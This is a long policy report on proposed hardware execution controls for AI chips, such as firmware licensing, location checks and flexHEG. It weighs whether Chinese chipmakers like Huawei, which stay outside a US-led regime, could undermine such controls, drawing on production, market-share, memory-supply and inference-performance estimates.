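# Chipmakers Outside a Licensing Regime and the Limits of Hardware Controls on Running AI Models

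## What would it mean for a chip to refuse an AI model, and why does its maker matter?

Execution controls are mechanisms in a computer chip, or in its built-in software, that would decide which artificial intelligence (AI) models the chip will run. No chip on sale is publicly known to have one. Since 2024, researchers have published fairly detailed designs for AI chips that stop working without a current licence, and the United States Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips end up. A chip that runs only approved models would use many of the same parts. The most obvious objection is that any such control works only on chips whose makers install it, so a company that stays out, as Huawei or Moore Threads in China might, could keep selling chips without it.

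An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for download and cannot take them back afterward. A model released this way is called an open-weight model. Running a trained model to get output is called inference, and people mostly do it on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs).

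Running a model, known as inference, takes far less hardware than training one. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a leading developer training a model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, whereas a single server with eight H100s can run many open-weight models. Inference speed often depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second, because the chip has to reread weights for each piece of text it generates. Makers of data-centre accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked type that very few firms produce at scale.

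In this report, a licensing regime means the laws and agreements that require chipmakers to install execution controls and determine which models are approved. A chip is locked if it has the control and unlocked otherwise. An outside maker is a chip designer that does not install the control, whether by choice, on its government's orders, or because no rule requires it to.

### How a chip can require permission

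Two research groups introduced the idea of licensed chips to AI policy in 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware (the low-level software that loads before anything else) is valid and current, and that the chip has an up-to-date "operating license", a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND proposed much the same thing as "offline licensing". O'Gara and colleagues mention a related commercial scheme that already exists, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences that unlock functions of a chip they own.

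*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most concrete early design, the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The design relies on digital signatures. The manufacturer signs each firmware release with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip holds the matching public key and uses it to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file.

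When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware in this way and refuses any version older than a minimum recorded in permanent memory, so its owner cannot go back to firmware that predates the licensing rule. It then checks for a licence. In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the identity number of one chip, a serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). The chip accepts the file only if the identity number is its own, the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, the allowance is a sensible figure, and the signature matches the regulator's public key. Without a valid licence, the chip reports an error and computes nothing. If the licence is valid, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter, and works normally until the meter reaches zero. It then halts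 and checks for the next licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which is about a week of work at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Petrie suggests recording spent licences in one-way fuses on the chip, of which perhaps tens or hundreds remain unused. If each weekly licence burned one fuse, a hundred fuses would last less than two years. A regulator would therefore have to issue larger licences, and a refusal would then take longer to have any effect.

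O'Gara and colleagues list energy, memory transfers and the use of particular arithmetic units as things a chip could meter instead of clock cycles. They credit Kulp's group with dividing the mechanism into licences, meters and throttling. Throttling need not disable a chip completely. In the RAND scheme, an unlicensed GPU would fall back to 1 per cent of its performance.

The design also depends on the manufacturer's cooperation. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip loads only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. If the manufacturer never shipped the licence check, issuing or withholding a licence has no effect on the chip. Nor can the government add the check later over the manufacturer's objection on a chip with this protection, because the signature requirement that stops an owner from removing the check would also block the government's altered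 firmware.

### How close the parts are to working

Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six months, with deployment possible within a year. Nvidia's public documentation implied that the H100 already had the necessary features: verified firmware, protection against reverting to older versions, and secure non-volatile memory. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years, but it had better physical security in mind. The two estimates are compatible because Petrie's quick version remains open to physical attack, and he offers it as a stopgap until better hardware arrives.

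Later work has mostly made the difficulty clearer. O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They point out that chip security has usually protected users from attackers, but here the attacker may be the user, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as he needs. They describe research on hardware licensing for AI as nascent. Their open questions include whether existing secure-boot technology would resist this kind of tampering and how to authenticate licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

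*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four grades of readiness: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. Ansari rated software that estimates a chip's location from the timing of its replies as near-term. Ansari placed hardware-enforced licensing, off-switches and remote disablement in the research and development grade, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The protections on the H100 exist for cloud customers who share a machine, and Ansari quotes RAND's finding that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The grades reflect one author's reading of the published literature, not tests on chips, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

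Hardware controls may not need to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that a state laboratory could probably open and edit a single chip but that doing so to thousands would be too expensive, and that a control is useful if breaking it costs a company more than obeying it. Petrie makes a similar point about attacks that do not scale. Both arguments concern attacks on locked chips, which are unnecessary for anyone who can buy an unlocked one.

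### Location, off-switches and the choice of model

Public discussion tends to use phrases such as "chip controls" or "kill switches" for three different functions, which require different information and are at very different stages of development.

Location verification checks where a chip is. In the method O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply with its unique private key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area. Congestion and indirect routes make the estimate less precise. An owner who extracts the private key can defeat the check by copying the key to a chip elsewhere. Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip is computing.

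An off-switch, such as the expiring licence above, determines whether the chip works at all. A regulator could combine the two functions by withholding the licence because the chip has turned up in the wrong country. But a licensed chip in Petrie's design will run any model its owner loads. He chose this deliberately. He writes that an on-off control is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some products in 2021, because an on-off control does not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

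A full execution control would need to choose which weights may run, and that function is still a proposal. A chip receives weights as blocks of numbers to multiply, much as it receives the numbers in a weather simulation. One could compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with a list. A list of banned models would be nearly useless, since changing one number in the file changes the fingerprint. A list of approved models would be harder to evade, but every adapted or compressed version would need its own approval, and the check would have to handle models split across several chips. Recognising a model from its behaviour on the chip looks harder still. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power draw and memory use, in cooperative conditions. Distinguishing training from other work is a much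 coarser task than distinguishing an approved model from a forbidden one, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who disguise their work.

The closest published designs are called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes additions to accelerators that would automatically guarantee compliance with agreements on "the development and use" of advanced AI. In the version Ansari describes, a second processor sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), describes rules that would limit the type and size of the computations a chip may perform. Such rules would not check a model's weights against an approved list, although the data the second processor monitors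 would include the weights.

Progress since then seems modest. An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *can hardware save us from software*, reports that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated in November 2024, but that the devices are not ready for deployment and no flexHEG project is currently active. Ansari also notes that some of the designers now think fully automatic checking on the device is unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see it as a violation of sovereignty.

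Cloud companies can already close a customer's account or refuse to host a model without any special chip. The customer can then go to a provider in another country or buy the hardware outright. Chip-level controls are appealing because they could still restrict a customer who buys the hardware, but that customer could also buy from a chipmaker outside the licensing regime.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

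The nearest legal equivalent to a chip refusing a model is a location check, which was still only proposed in a bill in early December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, it covers high-performance AI chips in two classes of the US export-control list, 3A090 and 4A090. The bill would also require chip manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

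The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic audits at the buyer's site are one option, so the department could satisfy this wording without requiring changes to any chip.

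People disagreed about whether the more demanding options were practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review.

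At the start of December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval needed to add the bill to the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They described the changes to the text as minimal. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. In the same week, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits.

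None of the reported provisions concern which models a chip runs. The act is meant to keep American chips from prohibited users. It does little about accelerators that Chinese companies sell in China, except where the foreign direct product rule applies, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The act is therefore a limited precedent for execution controls. It would establish that Congress can attach a security condition to exported chips, and the condition would apply to makers already subject to American law.

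### The objection as a chain of premises

The objection that outside makers would defeat a licensing regime sounds like a single claim, but it needs four things to be true together:

1. At least one capable chipmaker stays outside the regime and produces in quantity.
2. Its chips can run the models that the regime withholds.
3. Those chips reach the people whose use of the models the regime aims to prevent.
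4. Enough of those people switch to unlocked chips for the control to fail at its purpose.

Showing that Huawei would never install an American licence check establishes only part of the first claim. The second claim is not refuted by the fact that Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, because slower chips can still run a model.

A chipmaker counts as outside the licensing regime only if it is likely to refuse the regime's rule and able to manufacture chips. No rule on execution controls exists, so a maker's likely response must be inferred from indirect signs, such as how its government has treated comparable American demands and whether its main customers are beyond the reach of the states that would impose the rule. Output is easier to study, but a count of chips can mislead because chips differ several-fold in computing power and memory. Product announcements can also mislead, since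 a designer without access to advanced factories or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be unable to deliver in volume.

The best evidence that the chips can run the models would be timed runs of named open-weight models on named hardware, done by someone other than the vendor. Peak figures on a data sheet are little guide to the software, and each maker has its own programming platform: CUDA for Nvidia, CANN for Huawei, MUSA for Moore Threads. A model prepared for one platform may need considerable work before it runs well on another.

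Whether the chips reach the people a licensing regime is meant to stop depends on prices, retail listings, export sales, resale and cloud rental. It also depends on who those people are. A hostile government has its own industry and procurement budget. If the target is a small criminal group in Europe, national production totals would help little in judging whether a private person there can get a working card and the software to go with it.

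Switching is the hardest to establish in advance. No locked chips are on sale, so nobody has seen buyers choose between locked and unlocked ones, and the evidence has to come from cases where a control bound some suppliers but not others. Existing chips also complicate the question. Ansari, following CNAS, expects it to take a further four years after development before enough chips carry the new mechanisms, or five and a half to eight years in all. For most of that period, people would still own unlocked accelerators from Nvidia and every other maker. Evasion with an old Nvidia card would not be due to Huawei, so the objection applies only to the additional evasion that outside makers allow. That share should grow as the old chips wear out.

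Writers on hardware mechanisms have recognized this problem from the beginning, although they usually describe it in terms of the supply chain. The flexHEG memo says governments can impose such rules effectively only if they can assure others that no credible effort would be able to flout them. CNAS warned that on-chip governance would have "limited effectiveness without international buy-in", but argued that only a few allied countries would have to coordinate, because they hold the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. The supply-chain states it names for diplomacy are Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. China is not on the list, apparently because a maker without access to allied factories and tools could not build a competitive chip anyway.

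Ansari sees that reliance on concentration as the approach's weak point. As of 2023, TSMC, Samsung and Intel were the only firms making the most advanced logic chips, and hardware governance works while that remains true. China is investing heavily to end this concentration. The assessments Ansari collects range from a view that Chinese self-sufficiency is years if not decades away to a report that domestic chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which excessively strict export controls speed up innovation in the rival country. If execution controls have the same effect, stricter controls would help create the outside chipmakers that undermine the regime, making the first premise more likely.

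Most of this debate concerns training frontier models, which requires enormous numbers of the best chips, and O'Gara and colleagues say outright that hardware mechanisms should target frontier development. A lead in advanced manufacturing is a strong safeguard against outside chipmakers supplying that training. It is a weaker one when someone wants to run a model that anyone can download, because an outside maker then needs only chips that are good enough, in much smaller numbers. Ansari finds that the literature has not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

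## Which chipmakers would stay outside, and how much do they produce?

The companies most likely to stay outside a licensing regime led by the United States are Chinese. The market researcher IDC tracks 11 Chinese makers of AI accelerators (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). They would probably refuse a demand for execution controls. Beijing already makes Chinese companies seek approval before they import the Nvidia chips that Washington lets them buy. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists that Chinese people "will not accept a future in which others decide" whether they can have certain products, in answers Huawei published through Media OutReach Newswire (2026). Xu was promoting his company's chips, but a licence that a foreign regulator can decline to renew would create the kind of dependence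 he was describing.

The Chinese government might want its own controls on which models chips can run. Huawei's chips would then run whatever models Chinese authorities approved, but they would still be outside the American-led regime.

### Who designs the chips and who makes them

Huawei, which sells its accelerators under the name Ascend, is by far the largest of the Chinese makers. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, produces the current 950 series. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. Much of the previous generation came from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 by extending its export rules to foreign-made chips, so Huawei ordered through shell companies, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. The consultancy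 SemiAnalysis and the analyst Lennart Heim both estimate that Huawei obtained about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, this way in 2024. The Ascend 910C uses two dies, so Huawei could have obtained enough for up to 1.5 million chips.

Alibaba designs accelerators through its unit T-Head, and Baidu does so through Kunlunxin. Cambricon and Hygon are specialist chip companies. Younger GPU designers include Iluvatar CoreX and four companies known in China as the "four little dragons": Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame.

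Almost all Chinese chip designers have used TSMC at some point. As of September 2025, those the US had not blacklisted could still order simplified chips from it, made on an older process with at most 30 billion transistors. New US rules announced in November 2026 bar Chinese designers from foreign foundries such as TSMC and Samsung, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. The rules take effect 90 days after official publication.

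Chinese chip companies had already begun to move production to China. KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* reports that SMIC makes chips for several Chinese companies besides Huawei. MetaX says its C600 is made with an entirely domestic process and entered mass production in May 2026, according to Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*. It is harder to establish which foundry currently makes chips for T-Head, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads.

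Taiwan or the United States could in principle make an execution control a condition of manufacture for Chinese designers that order from TSMC. Once a designer moves to SMIC, nobody outside China can impose that condition at the foundry, although SMIC still relies on foreign equipment. Export controls that push Chinese designers away from TSMC therefore also remove one way of bringing them into a licensing regime.

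Designers outside China and the United States are much smaller. They include Rebellions and FuriosaAI in South Korea, Preferred Networks in Japan, Axelera AI in the Netherlands and Hailo in Israel, all of which have relied on TSMC or Samsung to make their chips. None of them appear in the chip sales database of the research organisation Epoch AI, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI says those five account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are among the countries whose cooperation CNAS thought on-chip governance would need, and if they joined, the regime would cover their designers. Israel is not on the CNAS list, but an Israeli designer would still need a foundry, and the foundry's government might have joined.

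### Shares of the Chinese market

IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of them and Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million, or 41 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives a matching breakdown by company. Baptista and Pan reported that IDC counted 2.008 million units in the first half of 2026.

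| Maker | Units shipped in China, 2025 | Share of units, 2025 | Share of units, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20.3% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 6.6% | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4.0% | not reported |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 2.9% | 4% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 2.9% | 5% |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 2.1% | 3% |
| MetaX | 66,000 | 1.7% | not reported |
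| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 | 1.2% | not reported |
| Others | 133,000 | about 3% | not reported |

The 2025 figures don't list Moore Threads separately, which suggests that it shipped fewer cards than Iluvatar CoreX. But its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.55 billion yuan (about $230 million), nearly 19 times the figure a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

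In the first half of 2026 Nvidia's shipments fell 44 per cent from a year earlier to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia's figure is hard to square with a statement that spring by Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, that its share in China had dropped to zero. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Huang may have meant only the chips that Nvidia itself could legally sell for Chinese data centres. Xu claimed in September that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, although he conceded that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect.

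Forecasts for the whole of 2026 vary more widely. The investment research firm Bernstein predicted in December 2025 that Nvidia would fall to 8 per cent of China's AI chip market, with Huawei at about 50 per cent and AMD at about 12 per cent, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). Chinese makers, including Huawei, would then have a combined share of about 80 per cent. TMTPost reports Bernstein's estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share as 54 per cent, while Tom's Hardware reports it as 40 per cent. Neither outlet says whether Bernstein measured units or revenue.

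The research firm TrendForce has published three different figures within a year:

- In December 2025 it expected domestic chips to take about 50 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and imports such as Nvidia's H200 nearly 30 per cent. The forecast appeared in TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025).
- In June 2026 it divided up the market for AI servers instead. It gave foreign suppliers 21 per cent, domestic chip suppliers 56 per cent, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves 23 per cent, as reported by Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*.
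- In August it returned to high-end AI chips and raised the domestic share to nearly 90 per cent, in TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026).

Most of the jump from 50 to 90 per cent probably comes from the H200. TrendForce made its December forecast just after Washington approved exports of that chip, and it assumed that Chinese buyers would order large quantities if sales went ahead. American regulators then required Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that Nvidia had orders for the chip but had not shipped any. By August TrendForce considered successful shipments "highly uncertain".

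The June figure differs because it is a share of a different total. Server counts and chip counts aren't comparable, and only some of the chips sold count as high-end. Global Times reports a TrendForce forecast that 5 million high-end AI chips will ship in China in 2026, up 83 per cent. That implies about 2.7 million in 2025, when IDC counted 4 million accelerators of all kinds. The 5 million is also a poor measure of Chinese production. In April, DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) estimated that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026.

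Chinese chipmakers could gain a larger share of their domestic market without shipping many more chips. According to Tom's Hardware, if that market stayed at 4 million units, they would have to ship 3.6 million to supply 90 per cent of it, 2.2 times what they shipped in 2025. It doubts that Chinese foundries and memory makers can manage this. If they can't, the domestic share would rise partly because the market had shrunk. IDC's figures show no such shrinkage so far, and it expects shipments to grow 19 per cent over the year.

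### Shares of the world's computing power

China's output looks very small as a share of world computing power. In a study of Huawei's chip roadmap, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so their combined computing power would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

Epoch based the estimate on memory supplies because it considers memory the tightest limit on Huawei's production. It matched each source of memory that Huawei could use to the Ascend model that could take it, then calculated how many chips each source would support.

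The largest group is 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, based on Huawei's reported production target. Epoch believes this chip uses something closer to LPDDR instead of HBM. LPDDR is the slower, cheaper memory common in phones and laptops, and the Chinese company CXMT already makes it in volume. Epoch infers this partly from a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei says the memory is HBM of its own design and does not say who makes it.

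Another 430,000 are older 910Cs, which depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms bought before US export controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the roughly 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million of that, including memory lost in chips that failed during packaging. The rest is enough for 280,000 chips if each 910C needs 128 gigabytes and one package in five fails. Epoch adds 150,000 because memory smuggled in 2025 would have left more of the stockpile unused.

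The last 320,000 are Ascend 950DTs, which need newer HBM. Epoch estimates that 240,000 of them use memory from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese firm, and that 80,000 use memory smuggled in 2026. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch derived them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

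To compare chips of different speeds, Epoch converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. An Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s of both types are worth about 540,000 H100s. The 910Cs add roughly 340,000, for a total of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips average nearly four H100s each and come to 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent within Epoch's confidence intervals.

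The comparison leaves out software, memory and the connections between chips. Epoch thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower than the figure on paper because its programming software is less mature than Nvidia's.

Other estimates mostly support the number of chips. Epoch's estimate of 800,000 Ascends for 2025 is close to IDC's 812,000, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million in 2026. If IDC is right about the first half of 2026, Huawei would need to ship more than 900,000 in the second half to reach that total. That would be a steep rise, though Huawei had planned full-scale shipments of the 950PR for those months.

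A senior Trump administration official gave a much lower number, saying in 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported the claim but noted that it excluded a stockpile of 2.9 million dies. That exclusion probably explains most of the gap. The official was describing how many new chips Huawei could make, while IDC was counting shipments, including chips assembled from Taiwanese silicon.

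DIGITIMES projects that all Chinese vendors together will have about 13 per cent of the world market in 2026. It appears to be counting chips, so a slow accelerator counts as much as a fast one. It expects Huawei to have just over half of the domestic market. If the other Chinese makers together matched Huawei's computing power, the Chinese total would be nearly 8 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei instead accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese AI computing output, as Epoch assumes, the total would be about 5 per cent of Nvidia's.

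### Why memory and yield hold output down

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and US rules have barred them from selling it to China since December 2024. A Chinese designer can therefore have finished processors but lack the memory to make the usual kind of accelerator.

No Chinese company could yet produce HBM in volume in late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT had sent samples of a recent type, HBM3E, to several Chinese designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. About 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix. XMC had been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody had confirmed any production.

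This makes Epoch's figure of 240,000 Ascends with domestic HBM in 2026 look optimistic, but the effect on its conclusion is small. Those chips contribute about 120,000 H100-equivalents, and without them Huawei's output would fall from 3.8 to about 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's.

Prices also point to a shortage. Chinese makers raised accelerator prices by 20 to 50 per cent in two months as memory became more expensive, according to a Reuters report cited in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Huawei's list price for a 950DT card rose above 250,000 yuan, about $37,000. One of Reuters' sources said Chinese companies had been getting advanced foreign HBM through the grey market, at higher cost.

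The processors themselves are hard to make as well. Yield is the proportion of dies on a silicon wafer that work. Defects fall more or less at random across the wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−DA), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit area. In Epoch's example, if 70 per cent of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip worked, the same defect density would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working.

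Huawei appears to have addressed this problem by making its dies smaller. Each of the two processor dies in the 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, and Huawei cut that to about 400 for the 950. At the defect density in Epoch's example, the yield would rise from about 18 per cent to 35 per cent. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it would supply over three times as many good ones. These yields are illustrative calculations, not measurements from SMIC's factories. The smaller dies also leave each chip with less silicon to compute with.

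SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of wafer processing to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Chips ordered in response to a sudden rise in demand would therefore take most of a year to make.

### How the gap may change by 2028 and 2031

Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. To estimate what Huawei could sustain, it modelled production with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the stockpile, smuggled memory and chips that use other kinds of memory. On that basis, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, compared with 25 times for total output. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte.

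Epoch expects the gap in usable HBM to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 as CXMT expands, while Nvidia's faster chips raise its advantage per gigabyte to 9-fold. Nvidia's overall lead would still be about 100-fold, with Huawei producing around 1 million H100-equivalents a year from domestic HBM.

Memory bandwidth is often the more relevant measure for running models, and Huawei does better on it. Epoch expects Huawei to ship 1.4 per cent as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 per cent as much in 2028, again if it uses only domestic HBM.

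Smuggling could raise the total considerably. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provided, its output would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch considers this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion.

The forecasts for later years are rougher. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the transistor density of a far more advanced manufacturing process by 2031. The first Ascend chip to use the technique should arrive in 2030. Stacking makes the yield problem worse, because every layer has to work. In Epoch's example, where 12 per cent of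 large dies are good, only about 1 per cent of two-layer stacks would be.

Huawei may move faster than its published plans. It said in September 2026 that the Ascend 960 would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. Finishing the design early does little to increase production if there is not enough memory for the chips.

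Someone who only wants to run a withheld model does not need to match Nvidia's total output, so the 880,000 H100-equivalents and who receives them matter more than the 3.8 per cent.

### Who gets the chips

Nearly all of these chips stay in China. Huawei based its $12 billion revenue forecast for 2026 on orders from large Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. IDC says government agencies, internet companies and telecoms providers are adopting the kind of accelerator that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon make.

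The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, although DeepSeek could take delivery over a longer period. Huawei also says it is deploying and testing a single cluster of 256,000 cards.

Xu said in September that Huawei lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China, so it had no plans for a full-scale expansion abroad. He said that several countries had "very strong demand" and that Huawei was running tests and supplying quite limited volumes there. He did not name the countries or give quantities.

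The foreign deals with published numbers are small, and none is a confirmed delivery. Huawei bid to supply 2,008 Ascends for data centres in Egypt, and the US State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei was pursuing a deal for some 3,000 Ascends in Malaysia, but the deal's status was unclear. Together the two deals would take about 5,000 chips, or about 0.3 per cent of the Ascends that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei was also talking to potential buyers in Saudi Arabia in 2025, and one person described its talks with the state data and AI authority as advanced.

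Malaysia may become a larger customer. In September 2026 its government was seriously considering Ascend 910Cs for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. People familiar with the plan did not know how many chips it would involve. A purchase would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. It would also go against a 2025 US warning that using the 910C anywhere could violate US export rules.

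Huawei could export more as its production grows, but Chinese demand is growing too, partly because of American policy. Many Chinese AI companies had been training models on Nvidia chips in South-east Asian data centres, and the US rules of November 2026 restrict that access. Much of the demand will now shift to Huawei, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. For the next year or two, foreign buyers will probably compete with DeepSeek and ByteDance for bulk orders of Ascend chips.

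## How far do their chips lag when the task is running a model?

Huawei's accelerators are several times slower at arithmetic than Nvidia's best, and the gap is growing. This slower arithmetic matters less when a chip runs a trained model for a few users, because the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in memory speed than in arithmetic speed.

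### Why inference is easier on a slow chip

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. A developer training on slower chips needs more of them, more electricity and more connections between the chips. But running the finished model takes only enough chips to hold its weights.

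Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. It handles many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) at once, so it can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for all of them. Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast this stage runs. In the second, called decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. With a single user, it has to reread the weights for every token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

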